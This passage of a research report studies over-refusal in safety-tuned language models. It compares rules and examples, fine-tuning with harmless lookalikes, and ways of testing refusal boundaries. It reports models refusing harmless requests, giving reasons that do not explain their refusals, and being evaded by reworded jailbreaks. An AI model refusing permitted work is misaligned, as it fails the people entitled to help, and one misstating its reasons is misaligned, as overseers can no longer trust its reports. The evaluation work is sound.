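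Examples are useful because the wording of a rule leaves some cases unclear. The word "permission", for instance, doesn't settle whether to help a landlord who wants to enter a rented flat. "Explain how to get into" is also vague, since naming the weakest type of window lock helps a burglar a little. One more pair of examples would settle that point by showing the lock assistant answering "Which window locks are easiest to force?" and refusing "Which of my neighbour's windows would be easiest to force while she's away?"

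A reason can sometimes settle such cases without an example. If the policy adds that people should be able to decide who enters their home, a model can work out that the tenant's permission counts. Anthropic takes this approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It generally favours judgement over strict rules, tries to explain the rules it does set, and wants Claude to understand the considerations well enough to construct such rules itself, so that Claude can also act well in situations the rules don't anticipate. Relying on reasons makes answers less predictable, because two models, or two people, can draw different conclusions from the same reason.

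### Rules and examples compared

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on 4,000 hand-labeled posts from the social network Bluesky. Models received either a policy of up to 3,014 words, or brief definitions with ten past posts for each type of violation and ten safe posts. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best set of examples. Only about 27 of those posts broke the rules, so a difference of 0.01 is a tie.

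Other models reacted differently to the examples. Gemma 4 caught 67% of the violating posts with the policy and 92% with examples, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 42% to 31%. GPT-5.6 changed in the same direction. Both flagged posts more readily with examples, as one would expect from a prompt with many violations and only ten safe posts. Choosing the moderated posts most similar to the new one made over-flagging worse, much as nearest-neighbour search surrounded the shed owner's question with refusals. The experiment therefore compares a policy that includes exceptions with examples that include hardly any, and well-chosen near misses might have done better.

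The written policy also needed exceptions. Models given only the definitions of violations flagged far too much. Detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Choi and colleagues' moderation store likewise refused too many requests until it had good conditions for permitting them.

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) supports rules more clearly. Policies that a language model drafted with the help of web research gave better moderation than a bare definition or human-written examples, on two small models and in all five categories tested. The gains were largest for violence, harassment and self-harm, where the paper calls a few examples "brittle". This suggests that examples alone may not settle what a vague word means. An example shows the right answer for one case, but if the model can't tell which feature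 decided it, the example doesn't help with the next. Placing each example next to the clause it illustrates, with a reason for the answer, reduces that ambiguity.

Neither comparison's main results include rules and examples together. The combination did best against harmful replies in Varshney and colleagues' tests, although their instruction said only to answer when it was safe. Kutasov and colleagues also believe that teaching principles and demonstrations together works best. The evidence is thin, but none of it suggests that a developer should drop either rules or examples, unless the prompt has little room. Majumdar and colleagues' examples made labeling 2.7 times as expensive with Gemini and 32 times as expensive with GPT-5.6, but that was largely because the posts contained images, and a few lines about locks would add very little.

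A written rule also helps only if the model follows it. Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta fine-tuned on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts when using its own categories and 0.24 when given Bluesky's policy. The general model used for comparison scored 0.44.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

A model can learn to write good reasons without basing its decisions on them. Zhao and colleagues found models refusing requests that they had internally registered as harmless, so any reason such a model gave would not explain the refusal. Prompting for reasons does not prevent these refusals either. When Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts, the models trained on refusals refused harmless requests about as often as before.

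Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to justify their decisions by quoting the policy. Each model left about half of the policy's 177 rules uncited. The models tended to cite the same rules when they agreed on a label and different rules when they disagreed. On posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. The citations don't show whether the models read the policy differently or each picked a passage to support a decision it had already reached.

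Some evidence suggests that training can bring models' explanations closer to their behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) studies models trained to explain their own conduct, including refusals. When these models learned new behaviour from other training data that contained no explanations of it, they also explained that behaviour accurately.

A developer can check the lock assistant's stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. Suppose the assistant refuses to help someone get into a neighbour's house, saying the neighbour hasn't agreed. The developer asks again, adding that the neighbour has agreed and left a key with a friend. If the assistant now helps, permission probably affected its decision. If it refuses again and gives a new reason, such as the risk of damaging the door, it is fitting its reasons to the refusal, and rewording them in the demonstrations is unlikely to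 change which requests it refuses.

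## Using the same examples for fine-tuning

The prompt experiments never compared near misses with an equal number of ordinary harmless examples, but fine-tuning experiments come closer. Researchers can train several copies of one model on the same refusals, change only the harmless examples, and test each copy on thousands of requests. Fine-tuning can also use far more examples than a prompt can hold, so developers are more likely to need it when a policy has many parts or differs from what the model does by default.

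### Why the results may not carry over to prompts

A model can generalize differently from the same text depending on whether the text is in its prompt or its fine-tuning data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash both ways on sets of invented facts. In one set, each fictional celebrity's name came before the description, and the model had to give the name from the description. It got nearly every answer right with the facts in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning. The gap was smaller on other tests, and it nearly disappeared when the model had to reason about a category that the facts barely mentioned.

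By analogy, a lock assistant fine-tuned on examples about houses might fail to apply the rule to boats. But refusals differ from facts, and they tend to extend to too many requests after fine-tuning.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts in which a nearby example suggested one answer and the rule running through the whole prompt gave another. About a third of the models tended to copy the example. A fine-tuned model has no examples in its prompt to copy, so a fine-tuning result is a better guide to the direction of an effect in prompts than to its size.

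### How refusals spread during training

In 2023, many open models trained only to follow instructions would also follow harmful ones. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe replies, mostly refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred made the models much safer without lowering their general ability. With too many, the models began refusing safe requests, such as how to kill weeds. The ordinary instructions could teach the models not to refuse everything, but few of them would have taught the models to answer a safe request that contained an alarming word.

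Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated this recipe with 1,000 refusals and tracked what happened during training. Refusals of harmful requests and of harmless lookalikes rose together. Their explanation rests on gradients, the directions in which each training example pushes the model's weights. If two requests x and x′ push the weights in similar directions, learning to refuse x also makes the model more likely to refuse x′:

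change in P(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where K measures the similarity of the two gradients. K was high between harmful requests and lookalikes, and ordinary training did not lower it. On this account, every refusal of someone breaking into a neighbour's house also pushes the model towards refusing the shed owner, and something else in the training data has to push back. The measurements used only 25 requests of each kind and looked only at the first word or word fragment of the reply, but that is where a stock refusal begins.

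### What remains when the harm is removed

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests this spread more directly. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each harmful request in a training set, then rewrote the request to include only those events. For example, a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a request for how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o would not answer a rewritten request, the researchers tried again.

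They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that other developers had altered to refuse very little. It refused 3.6% of the remnants before training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

That figure could mean that the model had attached refusal to filing cabinets and offices, or that it had learned to refuse everything. To tell these apart, the researchers reworded the remnants in three steps, each less like the original. The last rewording of the example asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office environment. After training on refusals alone, the model still refused 96.4% of these vaguest requests, which is close to refusing everything. A second model, a version of Llama 2 trained to refuse even after its reply had begun with a few words of agreement, was more selective. It refused 94.7% of the remnants and 61.9% of the vaguest rewordings.

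The pattern was also clearer when helpful answers to harmless requests carried 80% of the weight in training. Llama 3 then refused 71.4% of the remnants, 70.6% after a light paraphrase, 64.3% after one detail was removed, and 45.4% at the vaguest level. Refusals seem to become more common as requests more closely resemble the harmful training requests, on top of a large general rise in caution.

### 248 matched examples against 22,000 ordinary ones

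The same remnants can serve as near misses once they are paired with helpful answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compares 248 of them with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, each used alongside refusals of harmful requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, the set of difficult harmless prompts, Llama 3 refused 17% before training, 99.9% after training with the ordinary instructions and 59% after training with the remnants. But training with the remnants also led to more harmful replies than training with the ordinary instructions. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests covering 45 topics, the model complied with 86% before training, 1.4% after training with the ordinary instructions and 8% after training with the remnants.

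JailbreakBench gives a fairer view of the boundary, because it has a harmful set and a harmless set in the same format. The table shows the share of each that the models refused, harmful requests first. In the last column, the model learned by reinforcement, which rewards its own replies according to a rule, instead of imitating written ones:

| Harmless examples in training | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3, reinforcement |
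|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% / 10% | 22% / 6% | 20% / 10% |
| Ordinary instructions | 100% / 96% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 67% |
| Matched remnants | 97% / 56% | 99% / 75% | 95% / 18% |

After imitation training with ordinary instructions, Llama 3 refused nearly everything in both sets. With the remnants instead, its refusal rates on the two sets differed by 41 percentage points after imitation training and by 77 points after reinforcement learning.

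The paper's text overstates this success by saying that the method brought refusals of harmless requests "below the baseline level". Of the ten rates it describes, nine were higher than before training and one stayed at zero. Qwen2.5's refusal rate on JailbreakBench's harmless requests rose from 6% to 75%.

The ordinary instructions also did unusually badly here. After training with them, Llama 3 refused 96% of grade-school maths problems. The paper attributes part of the method's advantage on database questions to words such as "drop" and "execute", which sound dangerous elsewhere, but maths problems contain few such words, so a shift towards caution better explains those refusals. Lu and colleagues trained another version of Llama 3 on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 refusals, and it refused only about 41% of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 59% for the matched remnants. The starting models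 and training methods differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the gap between 59% and 99.9% exaggerates the benefit of matching.

A smaller comparison that doesn't rely on Alpaca also supports matching. When the researchers trained Llama 3 on reworded remnants with some details missing, its refusals of ordinary user questions rose from 21% to 55%, and to 60% with the vaguest versions. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 8% to about 4%. Near misses seem to work better when they closely match the corresponding harmful requests.

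The filing-cabinet example is flawed because only the harmless version contains the word "legally". If many matched pairs differ in this way, a model could learn that "legally" makes any request acceptable, and a burglar could then get help by adding the word.

### A boundary inside one topic

Most of these experiments taught models to refuse requests that almost everyone would refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues instead taught Qwen3-8B a policy on political manipulation that it did not already follow. Training on refusals alone made the model refuse most of XSTest's safe prompts as well.

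They then had a language model turn harmful training requests into pairs. Both requests in a pair kept the original subject, such as one country's border force, but one asked for facts and the other for propaganda or persuasion. They added about 5,000 of the harmless requests, with answers, to some 32,000 refusals and tested the resulting model on 1,539 new pairs. The refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on harmless requests and from 91.9% to 87.7% on harmful ones. That is about 443 fewer refusals of harmless requests and 64 fewer of harmful ones.

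Another comparison suggests that the matching mattered, and that an arbitrary set of 5,000 helpful answers would not have worked as well. One version of Qwen3-8B had already been trained on 5,000 general harmless requests with answers. It refused only 13.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, but 53% of the harmless halves of the political pairs. Adding the matched answers cut refusals on the political pairs' harmless halves to 4.6% and left the XSTest rate at 13.2%. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly. Its refusals on the harmless halves fell from 82% to 28.7%, and its XSTest refusals barely changed.

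This comes closest so far to the comparison missing from the prompt experiments. General answers seem to reduce general caution, while matched answers seem to correct the model near the boundary they describe. A lock assistant trained on pairs about permission may therefore still refuse to explain how to kill weeds, and a good XSTest score doesn't guarantee that the shed owner gets an answer.

López-Ávila and colleagues admit that their training sets are not perfectly matched, so the comparisons can't isolate what caused each change. They also have not finished checking for near-duplicates between the training and test requests. In both sample pairs they publish, the harmless half is a question ("What role did the Australian Border Force play...") and the harmful half is a command to advocate or write something. If most pairs follow that pattern, the model could have learned to answer questions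 and refuse commands. The test would not expose this, because the same method produced the test pairs. It would need a few factual requests phrased as commands and a few manipulative ones phrased as questions.

Who writes the helpful answers also matters. When the team replaced answers borrowed from another dataset with Qwen3-8B's own checked answers to almost the same requests, XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while harmful replies rose modestly. They suggest that training on borrowed answers shifts a model away from its normal way of writing. Kim and Kim moved the stock apology after the reason and found that the form of the refusals matters too.

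Builders of moderation filters already use matched examples on a large scale. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter whose training pool contains 155,769 harmless twins, each of which keeps the topic and alarming vocabulary of a harmful request and changes only the intent. The paper concludes that intent is the only difference left for the filter to learn from. That claim is too strong, because twins can still differ in length or grammatical form, as the political ones do.

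### Which words set off a refusal

The experiment at the start of this report, in which swapping in a neutral word restored a normal answer, comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *EVOREFUSE*, also estimates how much each word in a prompt contributed to the refusal. In a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, those two words contributed most, and "recipe" and "cake" contributed little. Llama 3.1 refused to say how to "bomb" a school test, but answered when the verb was "fail". Across the whole set of prompts, words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" had the most influence.

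The method partly guarantees this finding. EVOREFUSE generates prompts by repeatedly adding sensitive words, alarming contexts or strong emotions to a request and keeping the versions that a model is most likely to refuse, so the resulting collection will contain many trigger words. The individual swaps are better evidence because changing one or two words changes the reply, but there are only a few of them.

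Wu and colleagues also used 3,000 such prompts, with helpful answers, as training data for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives its refusals of XSTest's safe prompts and of JailbreakV, a set of harmful requests in the form of jailbreaks:

| Change to the model | XSTest (safe) | JailbreakV (harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 53% |
| A few examples in the prompt | 12% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests only | 47% | 81% |
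| The same, with lookalikes from OR-Bench | 10% | 70% |
| The same, with lookalikes from EVOREFUSE | 6% | 74% |

Adding lookalikes of any kind to the fine-tuning data removed most of the damage caused by training on refusals alone, and the searched ones did slightly better on both rates. Putting examples in the prompt changed neither rate much, so a few demonstrations may have little effect on a model that has already had extensive safety training.

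### Separating the two kinds of request inside the model

Adding lookalikes to the training data doesn't always work so well. Lu and colleagues tried it with XSTest's safe prompts and compared it with a method of their own, contrastive refinement, which comes before the safety training and uses no answers at all. It takes harmful requests and harmless lookalikes and adjusts the model so that, at one middle layer, its internal states for two requests of the same kind move closer together and its states for different kinds move apart. The aim is to lower K, so that refusals learned later spread less. Each cell shows the share of OR-Bench-Hard that the model answered, then the share of harmful requests that it handled safely:

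| Model | Standard training | Lookalikes added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% / 72% | 69% / 77% | 83% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% / 95% | 53% / 95% | 71% / 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 85% / 91% |

The contrastive stage helped all three models, while the added lookalikes clearly helped only one. XSTest is a poor test here because both methods used it for training. The contrastive stage also affected general knowledge, lowering Llama 3's score on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%.

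The comparison was a weak test of the lookalikes, however, because the set had at most 250 of them among some 21,000 training examples, or about 1%, and nobody had written them to match its harmful requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a much higher share, with 100 lookalikes alongside 200 harmful requests and 200 ordinary ones. Plain fine-tuning on those 500 examples raised the share of OKTest's harmless prompts that Llama 2 13B answered from 72% to 94%, and its safety score on JailbreakBench went from 96% to 97%. Llama 2 was over-cautious to begin with, so it had a lot of room to improve.

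They mainly wanted to know why lookalikes with correct answers sometimes fail to prevent over-refusal. In Llama 2 7B, harmful requests and lookalikes formed visibly separate groups at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more in later layers. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the overlap appears in a two-dimensional plot of states with thousands of dimensions, and groups that overlap in the plot may still be separate in the model.

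The gradients offer a more specific explanation. Refusals look alike, so training on them pushes the weights repeatedly in a few shared directions. Helpful answers differ from one another, and their pushes are more scattered. Chen and colleagues therefore changed how the model learns from each lookalike. If g is the push from a lookalike and Pg is the part of it that lies along the shared refusal directions, their method, GOAL, uses

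g̃ = g − Pg.

GOAL leaves the pushes from harmful requests unchanged and adds a contrastive step. On Llama 2 13B, it raised the OKTest figure from 94% with plain fine-tuning to 97%, so most of the improvement came from the examples. The method mattered more on Gemma 7B, where plain fine-tuning lowered the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that the model answered from 62% to 58%, and GOAL raised it to 70%. Developers who can't change the training procedure can still raise the proportion of lookalikes.

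### A better boundary or a different mistake

In nearly every experiment, harmless lookalikes bring back some harmful replies. The model may have learned a slightly imperfect boundary, or it may just have become less cautious about everything.

A simple calculation helps to tell these apart. Suppose the model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses above a cut-off, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width. If training moves only the cut-off, then

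z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

stays the same, where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. From the old rates and the new rate for harmless requests, it is then possible to work out how many harmful requests the model would refuse if only its caution had changed.

Without the political pairs, the model in López-Ávila and colleagues' test refused 91.9% of harmful requests and 32.9% of harmless ones. With them, it refused 87.7% of harmful requests and 4.2% of harmless ones. If the pairs had only made the model less likely to refuse requests in general, it would have refused only about 54% of harmful requests by the time it refused 4.2% of harmless ones. The pairs therefore taught it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even if it did so partly by their grammar.

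Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, ran the cleanest test of the cost. They trained Llama 3 8B on jailbreak prompts that sometimes got harmful replies from it, paired with safe replies that it had also given. A second copy received exactly the same examples in the same order, with a harmless prompt in the style of a jailbreak after each one. Both test sets in this table consist of prompts in that style:

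| Training | Harmful prompts that got harmful replies | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| With lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% |

Compared with training on harmful prompts alone, adding the lookalikes again did more than make the model less cautious. That change alone would have let through about 15% of the harmful prompts, but the model let through only 5.1%. The original model, though, would have let through about 2.7% if it had just become cautious enough to refuse 49% of the lookalikes. By this measure, the training made the model worse at telling harmful prompts from lookalikes, though including the lookalikes reduced the loss. The calculation is rough, because one column counts harmful replies and the other counts refusals.

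On a second pair of test sets, a version trained on a random half of the harmful prompts, along with lookalikes, did worse on both than the original model. It gave harmful replies to 4.4% of harmful prompts, up from 3.2% before training, and refused 39.8% of lookalikes, up from 20.2%. Gupta and colleagues write that harmfulness stayed well below the original model's on all three safety tests, but on this one it was higher.

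The paper also recommends training on the harmful prompts that the model most often fails to refuse. When the training data included harmless lookalikes, the model trained this way let through 5.1% of harmful prompts, against 7.9% for one trained on a random half. But it also refused 49% of lookalikes, up from 30%, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from extra caution.

The results differ partly because the models behaved differently before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B had no policy against political manipulation, and the altered Llama 3 in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* refused little, so both still had to learn a boundary between harmful and safe requests. Gupta and colleagues' Llama 3 already had one. Wu and colleagues' model did too and still improved on both tests, but their harmful prompts were jailbreaks and their safe ones were short, plain questions. A model that learned to refuse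 prompts written like jailbreaks would do well on both tests. Gupta and colleagues used the same style for harmful and safe prompts, which is a harder test and closer to what a developer needs to know.

The lookalikes shared the harmful prompts' style but not their topic, so the pairs were not fully matched. Nobody has run the same controlled comparison with pairs that differ only in the harmful element, on a model that already handles the topic fairly well. Until someone does, a developer whose model already answers the shed owner and refuses the burglar has little reason to fine-tune it on more refusals about locks.

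*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that training a model on helpful answers to harmless requests it tends to refuse can also make it less likely to refuse harmful ones. So a developer who wants to reduce over-refusal should keep refusals of harmful requests in the training set and measure how often the model refuses both kinds of request.

Even with a real improvement in the boundary, a model can fail to refuse too many harmful requests. In the political test, the model answered about seven more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it failed to refuse. Most developers would accept that trade-off for questions about locks but not for questions about nerve agents.

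## Testing whether the boundary was learned

The political test pairs may not show whether the model learned the intended policy or a rule against commands. A test can distinguish two rules only if it includes requests for which they give different results.

### Four groups of requests

The basic test crosses two properties: whether the policy says to refuse a request, and whether the request contains the cue that the developer suspects. For the lock assistant and alarming words, that gives four groups:

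- **Harmful, with the cue:** "How do I break into my neighbour's house while she is away?"
- **Harmful, without it:** "My neighbour is away until Sunday. How can I open her back door without her finding out?"
- **Harmless, with the cue:** "How do I break into my own shed after losing the key?"
- **Harmless, without it:** "How do I get into my neighbour's house while she is away? She asked me to feed her cat."

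Each thing the model might have learned predicts a different pattern:

| What the model learned | Harmful, cue | Harmful, no cue | Harmless, cue | Harmless, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boundary | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| The cue | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| A rule that needs harm and cue together | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| A caution shift | Refuses more | Refuses more | Refuses more | Refuses more |

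XSTest, whose unsafe prompts are small edits of its safe ones, mostly covers safe and unsafe prompts that contain a cue. A model that refuses only when a prompt is both harmful and contains a cue could therefore get a nearly perfect score on it. The developer can detect a caution shift only by comparing results, so they have to run the test before adding any demonstrations and again afterward.

The results in the next table are invented. They give the number of requests that the lock assistant refused, out of 100 in each group:

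| Group | No demonstrations | Five refusals | Five refusals and two answered near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, cue | 60 | 98 | 96 |
| Harmful, no cue | 36 | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless, cue | 16 | 74 | 18 |
| Harmless, no cue | 2 | 22 | 4 |

All four numbers rise with the five refusals in the prompt. A rule about alarming words can't explain the rise from 2 to 22 in the last row, so there is a caution shift. But a caution shift alone should leave the groups in the same order, and the harmless requests with the cue now rank above the harmful ones without it, so the model is also reacting to the words.

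With the two near misses added, both harmless groups return almost to their levels without demonstrations. The only large change that remains is in the first row, which rises from 60 to 96. This pattern fits a rule that refuses only when harm and the cue appear together, which the same near misses also failed to rule out in the eight-rule example. The model still answers 60 of the 100 plainly worded harmful requests, so the developer should add a refusal of a harmful request without alarming words, paired with a closely matched harmless request that is answered.

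*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) reports a test of a small model using this design. The model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests that contained alarming words and 8% of those that didn't.

Sometimes the test suggests that the model is reacting to a cue, but the developer doesn't know which words are responsible. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds them with a method from software testing. A program deletes part of a refused request and submits the rest. If the model still refuses, the program keeps the shorter version and continues cutting. If no deletion preserves the refusal, it tries deleting smaller pieces, and it stops when removing any single remaining word would get an answer. For a question about killing a Python process, only "kill" was left, and replacing it with "terminate"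 got a helpful reply. A request can have several such triggers, and a model may refuse a fragment for a different reason than it refused the whole, so the substitution is more convincing evidence than the deletions.

### Scoring both sides and whole pairs

Let h be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and b the share of harmless requests that it answers. The F1 score that Choi and colleagues use is the harmonic mean of the two:

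F1 = 2hb / (h + b).

A model that refuses everything has b = 0 and scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. The harmonic mean still hides a lot about which errors a model makes. In the invented results, it is 63% both without demonstrations, when the model answers half of the harmful requests, and with the five refusals, when it refuses half of the harmless ones. With the near misses it rises to 77%, which looks like success unless the developer also reads the second row. The harmonic mean also counts both kinds of error equally, which would suit few policies.

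If the test uses matched pairs, the developer can also count the pairs in which both replies are right, as Gardner and colleagues did with contrast sets. When the four groups are equal in size, an assistant that follows only the cue has a harmonic mean of 50% but gets both replies right in none of the pairs.

Published results often give only h and b, but the share of complete pairs must lie between h + b − 1 and the smaller of the two. On their held-out political pairs, López-Ávila and colleagues report h = 87.7% and b = 95.8%. With 1,539 pairs, that means 189 wrong replies to harmful requests and 64 to harmless ones. If all 64 fell in pairs that already contained a mistake, 189 pairs failed and 87.7% were entirely right. If none of them did, 253 pairs failed and 83.6% were entirely right. The range is narrow because both rates are high. For a model that scored 60% on both, it would run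 from 20% to 60%, so the pair count is most useful when the rates are middling.

### How large a difference has to be

When a model refuses a share p of n requests, the standard error of that rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. With 250 requests, the number of safe prompts in XSTest, the margin is ±6.2 percentage points at a refusal rate of 50%, ±3.7 at 10% and ±1.7 at 2%. The formula is unreliable for rates near zero. Three of the models in Jordan's comparison refused one of the 250 XSTest prompts, and an exact calculation shows that this result is consistent with a true refusal rate as high as about 2.2%.

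Ten requests per group are enough to distinguish rules that predict nearly opposite behaviour, but they leave a margin of error of 31 percentage points around a rate of 50%. Fifty requests in five wordings each provide less information than 250 independent requests, because a model that misunderstands one wording of a request will probably misunderstand the others.

To compare two sets of demonstrations, the developer should run both on the same requests and look only at those where the reply changed. Suppose the model refuses b′ harmless requests with set A but not with set B, and c′ with set B but not with set A. If the sets were equally good, a change would be as likely in one direction as in the other. The difference is significant at the 5% level if

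(b′ − c′)² / (b′ + c′) > 3.84.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 250 harmless requests with set A and 28 with set B. If the results are treated as separate samples, 16% and 11.2% are too close to show a real difference. McNemar's test instead looks at the replies that changed. If 16 requests refused with set A were answered with set B, and four changed the other way, the formula gives 7.2. An exact calculation puts the probability of a split at least this uneven at about 1.2% if the two sets perform equally well. If 60 replies had changed, 36 in favour of set B and 24 in favour of set A, the formula would give 2.4 and the difference could easily be due to chance.

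The test also works for pairs, by counting those where only one of the sets leads to correct responses to both requests. It accounts only for chance in which requests the developer picked, not for the effect of the order of the demonstrations.

### What to keep out of the demonstrations

Test requests should differ from the demonstrations in everything except the policy. If the demonstrations are about houses and offices, some test requests should be about boats and hotel safes. They should also have different openings, lengths, and ways of indicating permission.

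The writer's habits are the hardest thing to hold out of the test. Whether a person or a language model writes the pairs, the same habits can appear in both the demonstrations and the test, and a model that learned them will then score higher, as may have happened with the political pairs. A developer can ask a colleague who has read the policy, but not the demonstrations, to write 50 pairs by hand. If the model scores much lower on these than on the generated pairs, it has probably learned some of the generator's habits.

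Evasion needs its own test, because rewording requests has repeatedly defeated refusal training and still does. In September, Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that Gemma-4-31B, a recent open model, answered 12 of 647 harmful requests in one wording and 340 in another.

Karne's checks are worth copying. Two language models, and then two people independently, confirmed that each new wording made the same request as the old one. The graders compared every answer with the original request, so a mild answer to a mild-sounding question didn't count as harmful. For 86% of the requests that the model had refused in the bluntest wording but answered in a softer one, both graders judged at least one answer harmful.

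Karne also sampled eight replies to each request and counted the request as answered if any of them complied. A model that complies one time in ten would pass a test of one reply 90% of the time, but would fail a test of eight replies 57% of the time. This rule suits a policy that does not tolerate even one harmful answer.

For the lock assistant, plain rewordings are enough. A colleague rewrites each harmful test request in everyday language without the listed cues. A second colleague checks the new version against the policy, because removing a cue can remove the only sign of harm, as with "get into my neighbour's house". The developer then uses the paired test to compare refusal rates for the original and new wordings.

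Harmless requests need rewording as well, because a model that had learned the boundary would treat all paraphrases of a request alike. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a dataset with five paraphrases of each harmless request, some with softer keywords and some with harsher ones, and looks for cases in which a model accepts one phrasing and rejects a near-equivalent.

Training can reduce the problem, at least in filters. Karne fine-tuned one on harmful and harmless requests, each written at several levels of bluntness. The filter then caught 89% of the harmful requests that the main model would answer, up from 24%. But adding harmless lookalikes from OR-Bench taught the filter to treat indirect phrasing as a sign that a request was harmless. Near misses can thus introduce a new cue if the harmless ones are consistently less direct than the harmful ones.

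### What OR-Bench measures

Many recent studies use *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) because XSTest is too easy for leading models. *OR-Bench* measures over-refusal with 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts in ten categories and a hard set of about 1,000. It also includes 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything.

Language models did nearly all the work of building the benchmark. One wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five versions that were meant to be harmless but still provoke refusals. Three others voted on whether each version was safe. They sometimes rejected safe prompts because of keywords, such as a question about which methods of stock trading count as illegal. Cui and colleagues therefore had a model with little safety training answer the rejected prompts, and they added a prompt to the benchmark if the voters found its answer safe. As Zhou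 and colleagues point out, this judges the answer instead of the request. A harmful question can pass because the model happened to give a cautious or vague answer.

The check on the labels covered only 100 prompts. The "true" label was the majority vote of three paid workers, one of the authors and the voting models, so the models' verdict counted towards the standard used to grade it. The models agreed with that standard 93% of the time, but they labelled 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. The published percentages suggest this was just four prompts out of 25, so the real figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

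Cui and colleagues estimate that only 1.8% of the prompts that passed are harmful, but in a set of 80,000 that is about 1,440 prompts, more than the entire hard set. The hard set contains prompts that at least three large models refused, and mislabelled harmful prompts are the most likely to be refused. These errors may therefore be a serious problem in the hard set, which researchers use most, even though they hardly matter in the full benchmark.

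Harmful prompts in the hard set seem to be a serious problem. In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed a tenth of the set to 20 volunteers, and the majority judged about half of those prompts harmful. The raters also judged that Llama 3.1 8B refused about 58% of the prompts in this sample. Counting only prompts that most of them found harmless, the rate was roughly 27%.

The volunteers' labels are also imperfect. They agreed with each other only moderately, and they split evenly over a request to make a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop. Nearly all of them considered it harmful to ask how to express controversial opinions online while avoiding detection, though a dissident might ask the same thing. Such prompts have no correct label until a policy defines what counts as harmful. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-5 refused 66.2% of the hard set, but we can't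 tell from that figure how many refusals were mistakes. A developer can use OR-Bench to compare versions of one model, or relabel a few hundred prompts under the product's own policy.

The benchmark's main finding was a rank correlation of 0.89, across 32 models, between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. This suggests that models trade more over-refusal for more safety. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful replies in 21 open models. That result depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which did badly on both. Without Airavata, the paper's published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of about −0.38, a weaker version of the same trade-off. Neither figure is strong enough for a developer to measure only over-refusal or only harmful replies and infer the other.

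### Mistakes in counting refusals

Even with perfect labels, the test needs a way to decide whether each reply is a refusal. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Cui and colleagues used it for their 80,000 prompts and compared it with GPT-4's judgment on a sample. For most models, the two refusal rates were within three percentage points of each other, but for one version of GPT-3.5 the rate was 34.7% by phrase search and 40.2% by GPT-4's judgment. Their list also includes openings such as "I understand" and "It's important to note", which can begin a helpful answer.

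Phrase searches are especially unsuitable for comparing demonstrations, because demonstrations change how a model words its refusals. A phrase search would have missed the refusals of the models that Kim and Kim trained on reasons alone, making those models look both less safe and less prone to over-refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) avoids this problem on XSTest by having a language model classify each reply and instructing it to count polite redirections as refusals.

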